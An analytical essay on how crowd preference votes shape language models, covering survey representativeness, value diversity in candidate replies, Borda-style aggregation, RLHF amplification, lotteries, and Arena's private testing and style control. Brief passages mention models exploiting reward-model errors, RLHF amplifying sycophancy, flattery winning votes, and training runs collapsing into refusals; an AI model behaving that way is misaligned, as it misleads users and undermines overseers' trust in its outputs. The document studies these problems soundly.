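Before their conversations, PRISM's participants rated from 0 to 100 how important various qualities were in a language model. Helpfulness and factual accuracy both averaged 89 and good writing averaged 87, with most people's ratings close to these averages. Safety averaged 80, with more variation. Kirk and colleagues also asked whether a model should reflect the participant's own values or culture. The average was 54, and the answers were spread widely across the scale.

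This supports the argument that self-selection does little harm on questions with a correct answer. But the agreement is about general principles, which people may apply differently. The importance participants gave to a quality in the survey was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for preferring a particular reply. Nearly everyone wants helpful replies, but people may disagree about whether a helpful reply to news of a divorce is a list of lawyers or sympathy.

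HUMAINE's participants declared a tie between models on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but declared an overall tie in only 10%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely test safety. A crowd's overall votes may therefore contain almost no information about safety, even when the crowd cares about it and represents the public well.

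*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a Meta study of everyday prompts, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Preferences were similar across the five countries, and most of the variation was between people within each country. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the prompts were about topics such as travel, jokes and writing help rather than politics. PRISM's larger regional differences came from conversations deliberately weighted towards values and controversy. For everyday requests, recruiting equal numbers from each country may therefore do little good if the same kind of person volunteers in all of them.

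### Replies that nobody offers

Voters can only choose among the replies they see (the candidate set). Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both replies on the screen are secular, a voter who wanted a reply that draws on their faith has to choose on other grounds, such as length or warmth, and the site records a sincere vote that doesn't reflect their religious preference.

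To find out how often this happens, Zhang and colleagues first measured what people want. They wrote 60 everyday prompts and prepared four short replies to each. One was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model. They chose the other three by hand, one for each end of a scale of values and a balanced one between them. Most prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from international surveys. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values such as individual autonomy. Each participant saw 20 prompts in a local language and picked a favourite reply to each.

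Zhang and colleagues scored a traditional or survival choice as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1, and averaged each person's scores. Most people scored near the middle, but many leaned clearly in each direction. The researchers then had 21 models, including versions of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, answer the same prompts, and used a separate model, GPT-4o, to compare each answer with the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. Only 41% of the human scores were at least as high as the lowest model score on both scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, while in Hindi some moved toward traditional and survival values.

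The 41% figure is less reliable than it looks because it excludes every case in which a participant picked Llama's default reply. Americans picked it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. This concern is reasonable, but the exclusion also removes evidence that people preferred the kind of answer models normally give.

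The exclusion also leaves few choices per person. About 14 of the 20 prompts used the two main scales. If those prompts were split evenly between the scales, an American who picked the default at the average rate had only about three scores left on each. An average of three scores can be far from the middle by chance, so some of the variation between people is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues add that participants may have chosen replies for reasons unrelated to values. The survey still shows that a substantial minority picked the kind of replies that models seldom write, but the exact share is uncertain.

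The evidence on what models offer doesn't depend on these exclusions. Developers usually build a set of candidate replies by running a model several times at a "temperature" that adds some randomness to its choice of words. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four replies this way, on average 15% of the sets contained at least one traditional reply and 30% contained at least one survival reply. Changing the temperature didn't reliably increase the variety of values, because different words can express the same values. For example, when asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four replies with "Of course!" and then asked what was on the user's mind.

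A simple calculation shows how hard it is to fix this with more samples. Suppose each reply independently has a probability *p* of being traditional. The chance that a set of *n* replies contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the result for four replies is 15%, *p* is about 4%. A site that shows two replies, as Arena and compar:IA do, would then offer a traditional one in only about 8% of comparisons. Voters would have to read 23 replies each time for that figure to reach 60%. These numbers are only a rough guide, because *p* varies with the prompt and the model.

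A perfectly representative crowd would have the same problem. If 40 of 100 voters wanted a traditional reply and each judged one set of four, only about six of them would see one, and the other 34 or so would vote on sets without one.

Zhang and colleagues propose instead asking one model, in a single request, for a set of four replies that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply makes another of the same kind less likely. Although the instruction doesn't mention religion, tradition or security, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose from 30% to 53%. The model could evidently write such replies already but rarely did so by default. For the procrastinating user, one of GPT-4o's replies now offered a chat, another offered help with planning the task, and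 a third suggested starting with just five minutes of work.

### Training on similar and varied replies

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a model could learn a preference from each kind of candidate set. They took opening prompts from PRISM and used three sets of replies: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3 70B, the original PRISM replies from 21 models, and diverse replies from Llama 3.3 70B alone. A GPT-4o judge replaced human voters and always chose the reply that best fitted one target value, such as traditional values, so disagreement between voters could not explain a failure to learn the preference.

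They used four training methods on two Llama models. After training, the same judge compared the new model's replies with those of the original. A win rate of 50% means that the model hasn't moved toward the target. These are the results for the larger model, with traditional values as the target:

| Method | Ordinary replies, one model | Ordinary replies, 21 models | Diverse replies, one model |
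|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 50.5% | 51.6% | 58.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.2% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 61.6% | 58.9% | 79.4% |

The methods learn in different ways, but all of them need some replies that fit the target better than others.

- **Prompt steering** leaves the model's parameters alone and puts ten examples of preferred replies in its instructions. If these look like what the model would have written anyway, they give it nothing to follow.
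- **Supervised fine-tuning** makes the model imitate the chosen replies. When all four candidates are secular, the judge can only choose the least secular one, and imitating it changes little.
- **DPO** makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected ones. If the replies express the same values, the judge breaks the tie arbitrarily, and the model learns from differences that have nothing to do with tradition.
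- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimisation) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four new replies, the judge scores each against a reply from the dataset, and training favours those that score above the group's average. If the four are equally secular, they get similar scores and there is little to favour. Fine-tuning on diverse replies first probably helps because the model then writes some traditional replies for the scoring to reward.

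Using replies from 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models tended to express the same values. Voting sites may therefore offer voters little choice of values, even when they list many models from many companies.

GRPO is the hardest method to compare fairly. Some models trained on the ordinary replies with a small KL penalty collapsed into refusals, and some answered "no" to almost every statement. Zhang and colleagues often raised β, the weight on that penalty, to prevent this, which also kept the model closer to its starting point and could have lowered its win rate. But the two GRPO runs above that used replies from Llama alone had the same β, and the diverse replies still raised the win rate from 61.6% to 79.4%.

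Diverse replies didn't help in every case. When Zhang and colleagues used prompts to steer the smaller Llama model toward survival values, it won 42.8% of comparisons, compared with 49.4% using replies from the 21 models. Gains were also smaller for secular-rational values, toward which the models already leaned. One judge both labelled the data and scored the results, so its mistakes could have affected both, but this matters little for the main finding because the question was whether a model could learn that judge's preferences at all. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues tested only these two scales of values, a limit they acknowledge. Asking for diverse values may not help people whose tastes differ in tone, length or expertise.

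### Letting people ask for something else

Meta used the diverse replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A data-labelling company hired 3,603 annotators to make the comparisons, at $28 to $90 an hour. They came from the same five countries as the 15,000 people YouGov recruited for the survey, but were a separate group. The first set of replies in each conversation contained three diverse replies and one default, and later sets contained four diverse ones.

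Recruiting a balanced group proved difficult even at those rates. Many annotators over 55 had trouble with the software and needed help by video call. People over 55 made up 12% of the American group, 8% of the French and 4% of the Indian. In India, 69% of annotators were men. Every annotator also had to know some English, which probably raised the group's level of education. Zhang and colleagues ran a second round of recruitment and picked out a subset of 2,215 people with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education. If HUMAINE is right that age divides users most, the full dataset has too few of the people whose preferences differ most from those of typical volunteers.

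Diverse replies give people more choice, but they still have to pick from what Llama produces when asked for variety. Annotators could also explain their choices, which they did for 44% of comparisons. In a smaller study before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues let participants describe a better reply if none of those offered met their expectations. OpenAssistant went further by having volunteers write the replies themselves, although this takes far more work than voting.

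OpenAI has tried a method that takes less effort. By its own account, it first recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries to review replies on subjects where values matter. In a later study with the same prompts, participants ranked replies and then rated six criteria for a reply from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, so a religious participant could ask for a reply that mentions prayer even if none of the replies did. But OpenAI did not show these written criteria to anyone else, so we cannot tell from the ratings whether many others would want the same thing.

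## How pooled votes become one target and training exaggerates it

### One score for people who disagree

Although people want different replies, developers usually fit one reward model to everybody's votes. Its input is the prompt and the reply, with nothing about the voter, so each reply gets the same score for everyone. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Examples include the voter's identity and whether the voter was judging helpfulness or safety.

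The scores average over votes rather than over people. In the earlier example, style A got 60% of the votes because enthusiasts voted heavily, though only 34% of the public preferred it. The reward model therefore scores A 0.41 above B for everyone, and nobody can recover the 66% support among enthusiasts or the 30% among the rest from that number. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the same problem in real datasets, where developers can't sort voters into groups and estimate scores for each if votes carry no user labels and some people vote only once.

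Votes also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose one point from reading an irrelevant paragraph and 20% gain 20 points from learning about the grant. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but users would vote against it 80 to 20.

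Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank replies by average benefit from such comparisons alone. They add that giving more weight to strong feelings risks making the model cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Collecting slightly more data from each person would help. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, reports that under some conditions two votes from each person are enough to work out the mix of voters who took part.

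### The Borda count

With only two replies, the one with more votes gets the higher score. With three or more, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when voters' differences are hidden, Bradley-Terry scores rank replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average win rate against the other candidates.

At the best fit, the formula's predicted average win rate for each reply equals that reply's actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so replies with higher actual averages must have higher scores.

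This ranking can differ from the majority's choice. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours:

- Two people prefer red, then green, then blue.
- Three people prefer blue, then red, then green.

Blue is the first choice of a majority and beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red wins the Borda count, which gives two points for each first place and one for each second, with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. If we fit the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, red also scores about 0.31 higher than blue. The formula then predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, but blue wins 60% of those votes. One score per colour can't reproduce all three head-to-head results, and red's score is higher because all five voters prefer it to green.

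Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 2,048 simulated votes from the same population. After RLHF, the model almost always gave red as its favourite colour. When they removed green from the options and repeated the training, it almost always gave blue.

All five people rank green immediately below red, so green could represent a slightly worse paraphrase of the same reply. Adding green turned red's defeat into a victory. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of one answer. Zhang and colleagues found that candidate sets tend to contain similar replies, so a reply's score may depend partly on how many near-copies of it the voters saw.

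The Borda count also has defenders. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule favours broadly acceptable replies over those a narrow majority prefers, and that critics think this rewards blandness. Nobody puts red last, while two of the five people put blue last, so whether red is the wrong answer depends on whether a model should please the majority or avoid annoying the minority.

The rule also rewards insincere voting, which is harder to defend. If blue's three supporters pretend to prefer green to red, red falls to 4 points, green rises to 5, and blue wins with 6. An organised group on a voting site could do the same by voting against the most popular rival whenever it appears.

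The theorem assumes unlimited votes, random pairs of replies, and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Real reward models must generalise from limited data, which ties the score of one reply to the scores of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a reward model that only adds up weighted features of a reply can't reproduce the Borda count. According to Halpern and colleagues, such a model can even give a higher score to a reply that every voter likes less.

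The result also depends on how developers collect and process the votes. Some keep only the majority's choice on each pair, so the scores reflect how many head-to-head contests each reply wins, which would put blue first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that RLHF respects majorities if a single person judges each comparison. This may be close to what happens on Arena and compar:IA, where visitors write their own prompts and two people rarely see the same pair of replies. But the "majority" on each pair is then one person, and the reward model still has to average over people when it generalises to similar pairs.

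### From 60% of votes to 98% of replies

The next step, reinforcement learning, turns differences in score into much larger differences in what the model writes. Let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of writing reply y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reply's score. With a KL penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

To find the best p, define a candidate solution

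p\*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p\*(y) / p₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the first expression, p₀ cancels and leaves

β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of p from p\*)

Training can't change the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p\*, so p\* is the best solution. The trained model's probabilities are therefore proportional to the starting probabilities times exp(reward/β). *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of this proof. DPO has the same solution.

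For two replies, Z cancels:

odds of A after training = odds of A before training × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r_A − r_B) is the odds that A wins a vote. Training raises those odds to the power 1/β. In the running example, A wins 60% of votes, so its odds are 1.5 to 1. If the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, then at β = 0.1 the odds after training are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The trained model then writes A 98% of the time, although only 34% of the public prefers it.

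The table shows A's share of replies at other values of β, and what would have happened if everyone had voted once.

| β | A's share, trained on the site's votes | A's share, trained on a vote of the whole public |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 0.0001% |

Self-selection moved the vote by 26 percentage points, but at β = 0.1 it moves the model's behaviour by 98 points. A small bias can have a large effect when opinion is almost evenly split. If unrepresentative voting raises A from 48% to 52% of votes, A's share of the model's replies rises from 31% to 69%.

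Values of β this low are normal. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. They calculate that at β = 0.1, a reply that 80% of people prefer would appear 99.9999% of the time. Doubling every gap between the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving β.

Developers can get a similar result without further training by having the model write several replies and showing the user the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats both methods as ways of reweighting the starting model. If styles A and B are equally likely and A scores higher, a user shown the best of six replies will see style A 98% of the time, because at least one of the six will be in that style. With this method, the size of A's lead doesn't matter, so 51% of the vote has the same effect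 as 90%.

The starting model's own preference can offset the votes. If it wrote B 58 times as often as A, the same training at β = 0.1 would only make the two equally likely. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* finds that the shift is almost zero where the starting model is already confident. Curators' preferences probably have the most effect where the starting model favored no option strongly, which may include many choices of tone and layout.

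### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for training that leads a model to virtually disregard minority preferences. They emphasise that this can happen even if the reward model represents voters perfectly. One cause is a small β, and another is the starting model, because the formula multiplies by its probabilities. Even at β = 1, if the starting model writes A only 10% of the time, a 60% vote for A raises A's share to just 14%. If the starting model never writes A, no vote can make the trained model write it.

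Starting models are often this lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of replies to the same prompt with Llama-2-7B, the starting model frequently assigned one reply almost all of the pair's combined probability. They suggest this may be due to length, since every extra word makes a particular reply less probable. The result is therefore weaker evidence about opinions, because two long replies can express the same view and still have very different probabilities.

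Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety:

average reward − average of ln p(y)

The solution is p(y) proportional to exp(r(y)), with no starting model and no β. In the running example, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, the same as A's share of the votes.

In practice, this produced gibberish. On a small model, OPT-1.3B, perplexity rose from about 7 with ordinary RLHF to 2,344. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and lower values usually mean more natural text. Almost all possible strings of words are meaningless, and a bonus for variety rewards the model for writing them. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the bonus only to text that the starting model considered reasonably likely, and kept a KL penalty for the rest.

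With this change, the mismatch between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's fell by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, compared with ordinary RLHF. These results came from favourable settings. On Llama at β = 0.1, the best reduction was 13%. Fluency declined only slightly, but in the Llama run with the 29% improvement, average reply length more than doubled and a standard measure of variety fell.

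Slocum and colleagues take a less drastic approach, Soft Preference Learning. The KL penalty both keeps the model close to its starting point and rewards variety. They weight these two effects separately, so a developer can increase variety without tying the model more tightly to the starting model. With a weight of 1 on variety, the model reproduces the split in the votes, apart from some remaining influence of the starting model. In their tests, quality began to fall before the weight reached 1, and an intermediate setting worked best.

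Both methods are meant to match the votes, so neither corrects for who cast them. In the running example, a perfect match gives A 60% of replies, which is more than the 34% of the public who want it but much closer to that share than 98% is.

### Maximal lotteries

Some researchers would rather change the voting rule to a maximal lottery, which draws a reply at random. Its probabilities are set so that no other reply or mixture of replies beats it on average. This means voters prefer the drawn reply to any fixed alternative at least half the time, counting ties as half.

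A maximal lottery gives all the probability to an option that beats every other head to head, which in the colour example is blue. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma with a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it named blue almost every time, whether or not green was an option.

The lottery mixes options only when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana prefers red, then blue, then green; Bob prefers green, then red, then blue; and Carla prefers blue, then green, then red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The maximal lottery gives each colour a one-third chance, and the model trained to approximate it did roughly the same. The RLHF model returned green every time, only because of randomness in training.

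Maximal lotteries therefore handle circular majorities fairly. Exact copies of a reply don't affect the other replies' chances, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies, such as paraphrases, still can. Maximal lotteries also don't prevent exaggeration. If style A beats style B by 60 to 40, the lottery picks A every time, which is more extreme than RLHF at β = 0.1. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) proves that smoothly adjusting the payoffs in this kind of training can't make it match people's preferences exactly. The lottery also depends on who votes, since it starts from the pooled results.

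Khalaf and colleagues address that dependence with robust lotteries, which they developed for choosing among finished models. A robust lottery maximizes the lowest win rate it could have in any group, against any alternative. The guarantee can't exceed 50%, because the alternative could be the lottery itself. Developers can also choose a weaker version that protects only against limited errors in the groups' sizes.

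In the running example, the two groups are enthusiasts and everyone else, and the robust lottery has to protect against any mix of them. A lottery that always picks A wins only 30% of comparisons with B among ordinary people, and one that always picks B wins only 34% of comparisons with A among enthusiasts. The robust lottery picks A 44% of the time and B 56%, which guarantees both groups a win rate of at least 41%. The number of votes each enthusiast casts doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only the preferences within each group. For the same reason, enthusiasts get as much protection as everyone else, although they are a tenth of the public.

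The mix of four Arena models described earlier was a robust lottery. Robust lotteries also raised the worst-off group's win rate on HUMAINE's votes, and only slightly lowered the best-off group's. But Khalaf and colleagues could only protect groups they could identify, which were prompt languages on Arena and ethnic groups in HUMAINE. A group that never votes gets no protection, and neither does a minority inside every group, because the robust lottery always picks A if most people in each group prefer A.

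### When exaggeration helps

Raising the odds to the tenth power, as happens at β = 0.1, is useful when a question has one correct answer and most voters recognise it. If 80% of voters recognise the correct answer to a sum, a model that started undecided will give that answer almost every time, rather than only 80% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore recommend preference matching only for prompts with no single correct answer. But when most voters are wrong, the model is wrong even more often than they are. If only 45% pick the correct answer, the same model gives it just 12% of the time.

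Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium mathematics problems, but training for variety worked better on hard ones, where the model could make up to 128 attempts. This is because a model that always tries the most popular method never finds the solution if that method fails.

Exaggeration also helps when disagreement comes from careless voting. Slocum and colleagues mention a widely used dataset in which raters disagreed 37% of the time, and say much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise. However, the analysis that Xu and colleagues cite suggests that error alone explains only a minority of disagreements.

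Real training usually stops before the model reaches the formula's 98%, which assumes unlimited flexibility and perfect optimisation. Developers often stop early, partly because longer training lets the model exploit mistakes in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the exaggeration but leaves the target unchanged, so further training continues in the same direction. Stopping early or raising β also keeps the model closer to its starting point, which, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues note, is not guaranteed to reflect what people want. If the starting model wrote A half the time, a run that stops midway might write A 75% of the time, but that figure would depend on when the developer stopped and not on how many people prefer A.

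## Votes between anonymous models, and tuning to the voters

Arena supports using votes both to train a model and to choose which version to release, on a far larger scale than the volunteer projects. Researchers at UC Berkeley started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

### How Arena works and who votes

Voting works much as it does on compar:IA, with the models' names hidden until the visitor picks a reply or chooses "tie" or "both bad". If the visitor continues the conversation, a new pair of models responds, and both receive the winning reply as context. Visitors can also chat with models they choose by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes between hidden models count toward the rankings.

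In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported over 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors as of June 2026. Angelopoulos tells voters that they are "guiding AI towards your values" and likens voting on Arena to taking part in a democracy. Unlike an election, which gives each person one vote, Arena invites visitors to cast as many as they like.

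The FAQ describes voters only in general terms, as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Their prompts give a better idea of who they are. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that in mid-2025, 26% of prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics, and slightly more than half were in English. About 30% of votes followed an earlier vote in the same conversation, and one conversation produced 118 votes.

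Arena doesn't pay its voters. In a June 2025 introduction to the site, LMArena argued that this makes their votes better, because the voters are genuinely interested and include experts whom labelling firms can't hire. As with compar:IA, this is a reason to expect careful votes, but not representative ones.

### What developers receive

In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, offered developers early access to votes on their own models, drawn from data it would later publish. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena goes further by sharing conversation data with the developers of unreleased models it tests, to help improve those models. The policy sets no limit on how much data Arena shares. It reserves at least 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased one.

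Arena also sells this kind of feedback. In September 2025 LMArena launched a paid service that gives developers detailed evaluations and samples of the underlying votes. By June 2026 its annualized revenue had reached $100 million. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) describes this revenue as dependent on how much customers use the service. Arena promises to treat all models alike, but it ranks its own customers, and it has a commercial interest in persuading them that its voters are a good guide.

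Since July 2026, developers have been able to get a score without waiting for people to vote. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and uses it in place of human voters. In a test on models released after the reward model's training data ended, its ranking had a correlation of over 0.98 with the voters' ranking. Arena suggests using it to shortlist models before a live test, which would let a company screen far more versions against voters' tastes than voters could judge.

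### Private tests before release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated who benefits from this access. They combined public records, battles they scraped from the site and their own data, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared less often than its rivals.

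They estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models were in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had 29.7% combined, and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. Shares of battles don't show exactly what data each company received or used. But a company that runs its own model gets every prompt Arena sends to it, while developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to rely on the data Arena releases.

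Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the critics had put them at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The disagreement is mostly about labels, since the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often because visitors enjoy them more, and that large companies often have several of them.

Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. They also found ten from Google and none from academic labs, and concluded that only some developers knew about private testing. Arena answered that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that anyone could test as many versions as the platform had room for.

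Testing many versions can raise the top score through luck alone, because every score contains some random error and the highest is likely to come from a version that had a lucky run of votes. Singh and colleagues simulated this and reported a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from testing 20. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in.

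These numbers are on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 100 points therefore means winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 11 points means winning just under 52%.

A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the role of luck. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a model's score has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of 50 identical models would, on average, score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum Arena now aims for, it would score about 25 points too high.

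But versions of a model usually differ, and the gain from choosing one that voters really do prefer remains when new votes come in. Suppose a company tests 27 versions with 1,000 votes each, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). The winner would score about 46 points above the average version. With new votes, its lead would fall by about 11 points to 35, enough to win 55% of comparisons with an average version.

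Arena sees this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model, which is true if "best" means best liked by Arena's voters. When Arena has tested a model before release, it now marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This corrects the leaderboard for luck but doesn't change which version the company chose.

Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, as one would expect for identical models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, but their margins also overlap slightly. The experiment shows that small differences in rank mean little, but two pairs are too few to measure the benefit of choosing among dozens of versions.

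### Training on Arena conversations

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. They kept the amount of training the same and changed only the share of examples that came from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks.

They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging each reply against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to check performance outside Arena.

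| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The paper reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. MMLU scores were slightly lower with Arena data, so the data brought no benefit on that test. The evidence that it did harm is weak, because the model with the most Arena data scored higher than the one with 30%.

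Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge can't show a 112% gain on Arena itself, where people write new prompts and vote. This is a fair objection. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation across existing models may not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt.

MMLU is also a limited comparison. Models acquire most of the knowledge it tests before post-training, so the scores can't show whether people who never visit Arena would like the new replies more or less. That would take votes from a different group of people.

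In October 2026, Arena reported that training the image model FLUX.2-dev on 5 million Arena votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, lifted it to second place on the live leaderboard. The summary doesn't separate the effect of the votes from that of the criteria, but the result suggests that developers can train models to appeal to Arena's voters.

Some of the gain could come from seeing the same questions again. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting close matches. LMArena says that it's impossible to prepare for the prompts because around 70% of them are new each month. But a developer can learn that visitors ask about code and prefer a certain kind of answer without having the exact prompts.

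### Llama 4 Maverick

The clearest case of tuning to Arena's voters came in April 2025, when Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one Arena had ranked, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". According to the conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer that tested 27 private versions then entered the public leaderboard in second place.

Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement Willison (2025) quoted on 8 April. It also said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles for people to inspect, and added the publicly downloadable version.

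People who downloaded Maverick therefore didn't get the model that the voters had liked. Arena didn't explain in its statement how Meta customised the experimental version, so we can't tell from this case whether the tuning would have made Maverick worse for ordinary users. But Meta did consider these voters' preferences worth a separate version.

Arena now requires a company that offers a model on the site before releasing it publicly to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. If the two versions differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the public one. This stops a company from advertising one model and releasing another, but the company can still tune the model it releases.

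### Length, formatting and tone

Some of the voters' preferences are easy to measure. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard with published estimates of how style affects votes. Scale sells training data to AI developers, and Meta invested in it in June 2025 (Sacra, *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*). Scale therefore has an interest both in how developers judge data and in how Meta's models rank.

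On Showdown, a reply that was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one that was 2,000 tokens longer won 67% (a token is a word or part of one). Voters also favoured replies with more formatting, such as headings and lists. Both Scale and Arena use "style control" to separate these effects from the rest of a model's appeal. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

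P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ × style difference))

The style difference might be the number of extra tokens in A's reply, and γ measures how much each extra token helps A win the vote. If there are several style features, each has its own γ. The leaderboard fits the scores and the γ values together, then ranks the models by their scores alone, as if all replies had the same style.

The formula can fit both because the difference in length between two models' replies varies from prompt to prompt. If A wins more often when its reply is much longer than B's, the formula attributes those extra wins to length. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a gap of 0.41, and A's usual extra length accounts for 0.30 (an invented figure) of that 0.41. The remaining gap is 0.11, so A would win only about 53% of comparisons at equal length.

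Style control changed Showdown's rankings. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tends to write long replies, fell from first place to fourth. OpenAI's o3 often left out formatting, and controlling for formatting alone raised it from ninth to fifth.

The method can also remove too much. A long reply might win because it explains something the short one leaves out, but the formula would still count the win as an effect of length. Scale ran into a similar problem with loading time. Voters preferred slower replies, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. But a model that spends longer reasoning may also give a better answer, in which case controlling for loading time penalises it for the improvement.

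Style control adjusts only for features it counts, such as tokens and headings. A warm tone, a confident manner, flattery or a plausible mistake can still win votes. LMArena has worked on similar controls for sentiment, and according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it launched a ranking in July 2026 that takes factual accuracy into account as well as votes.

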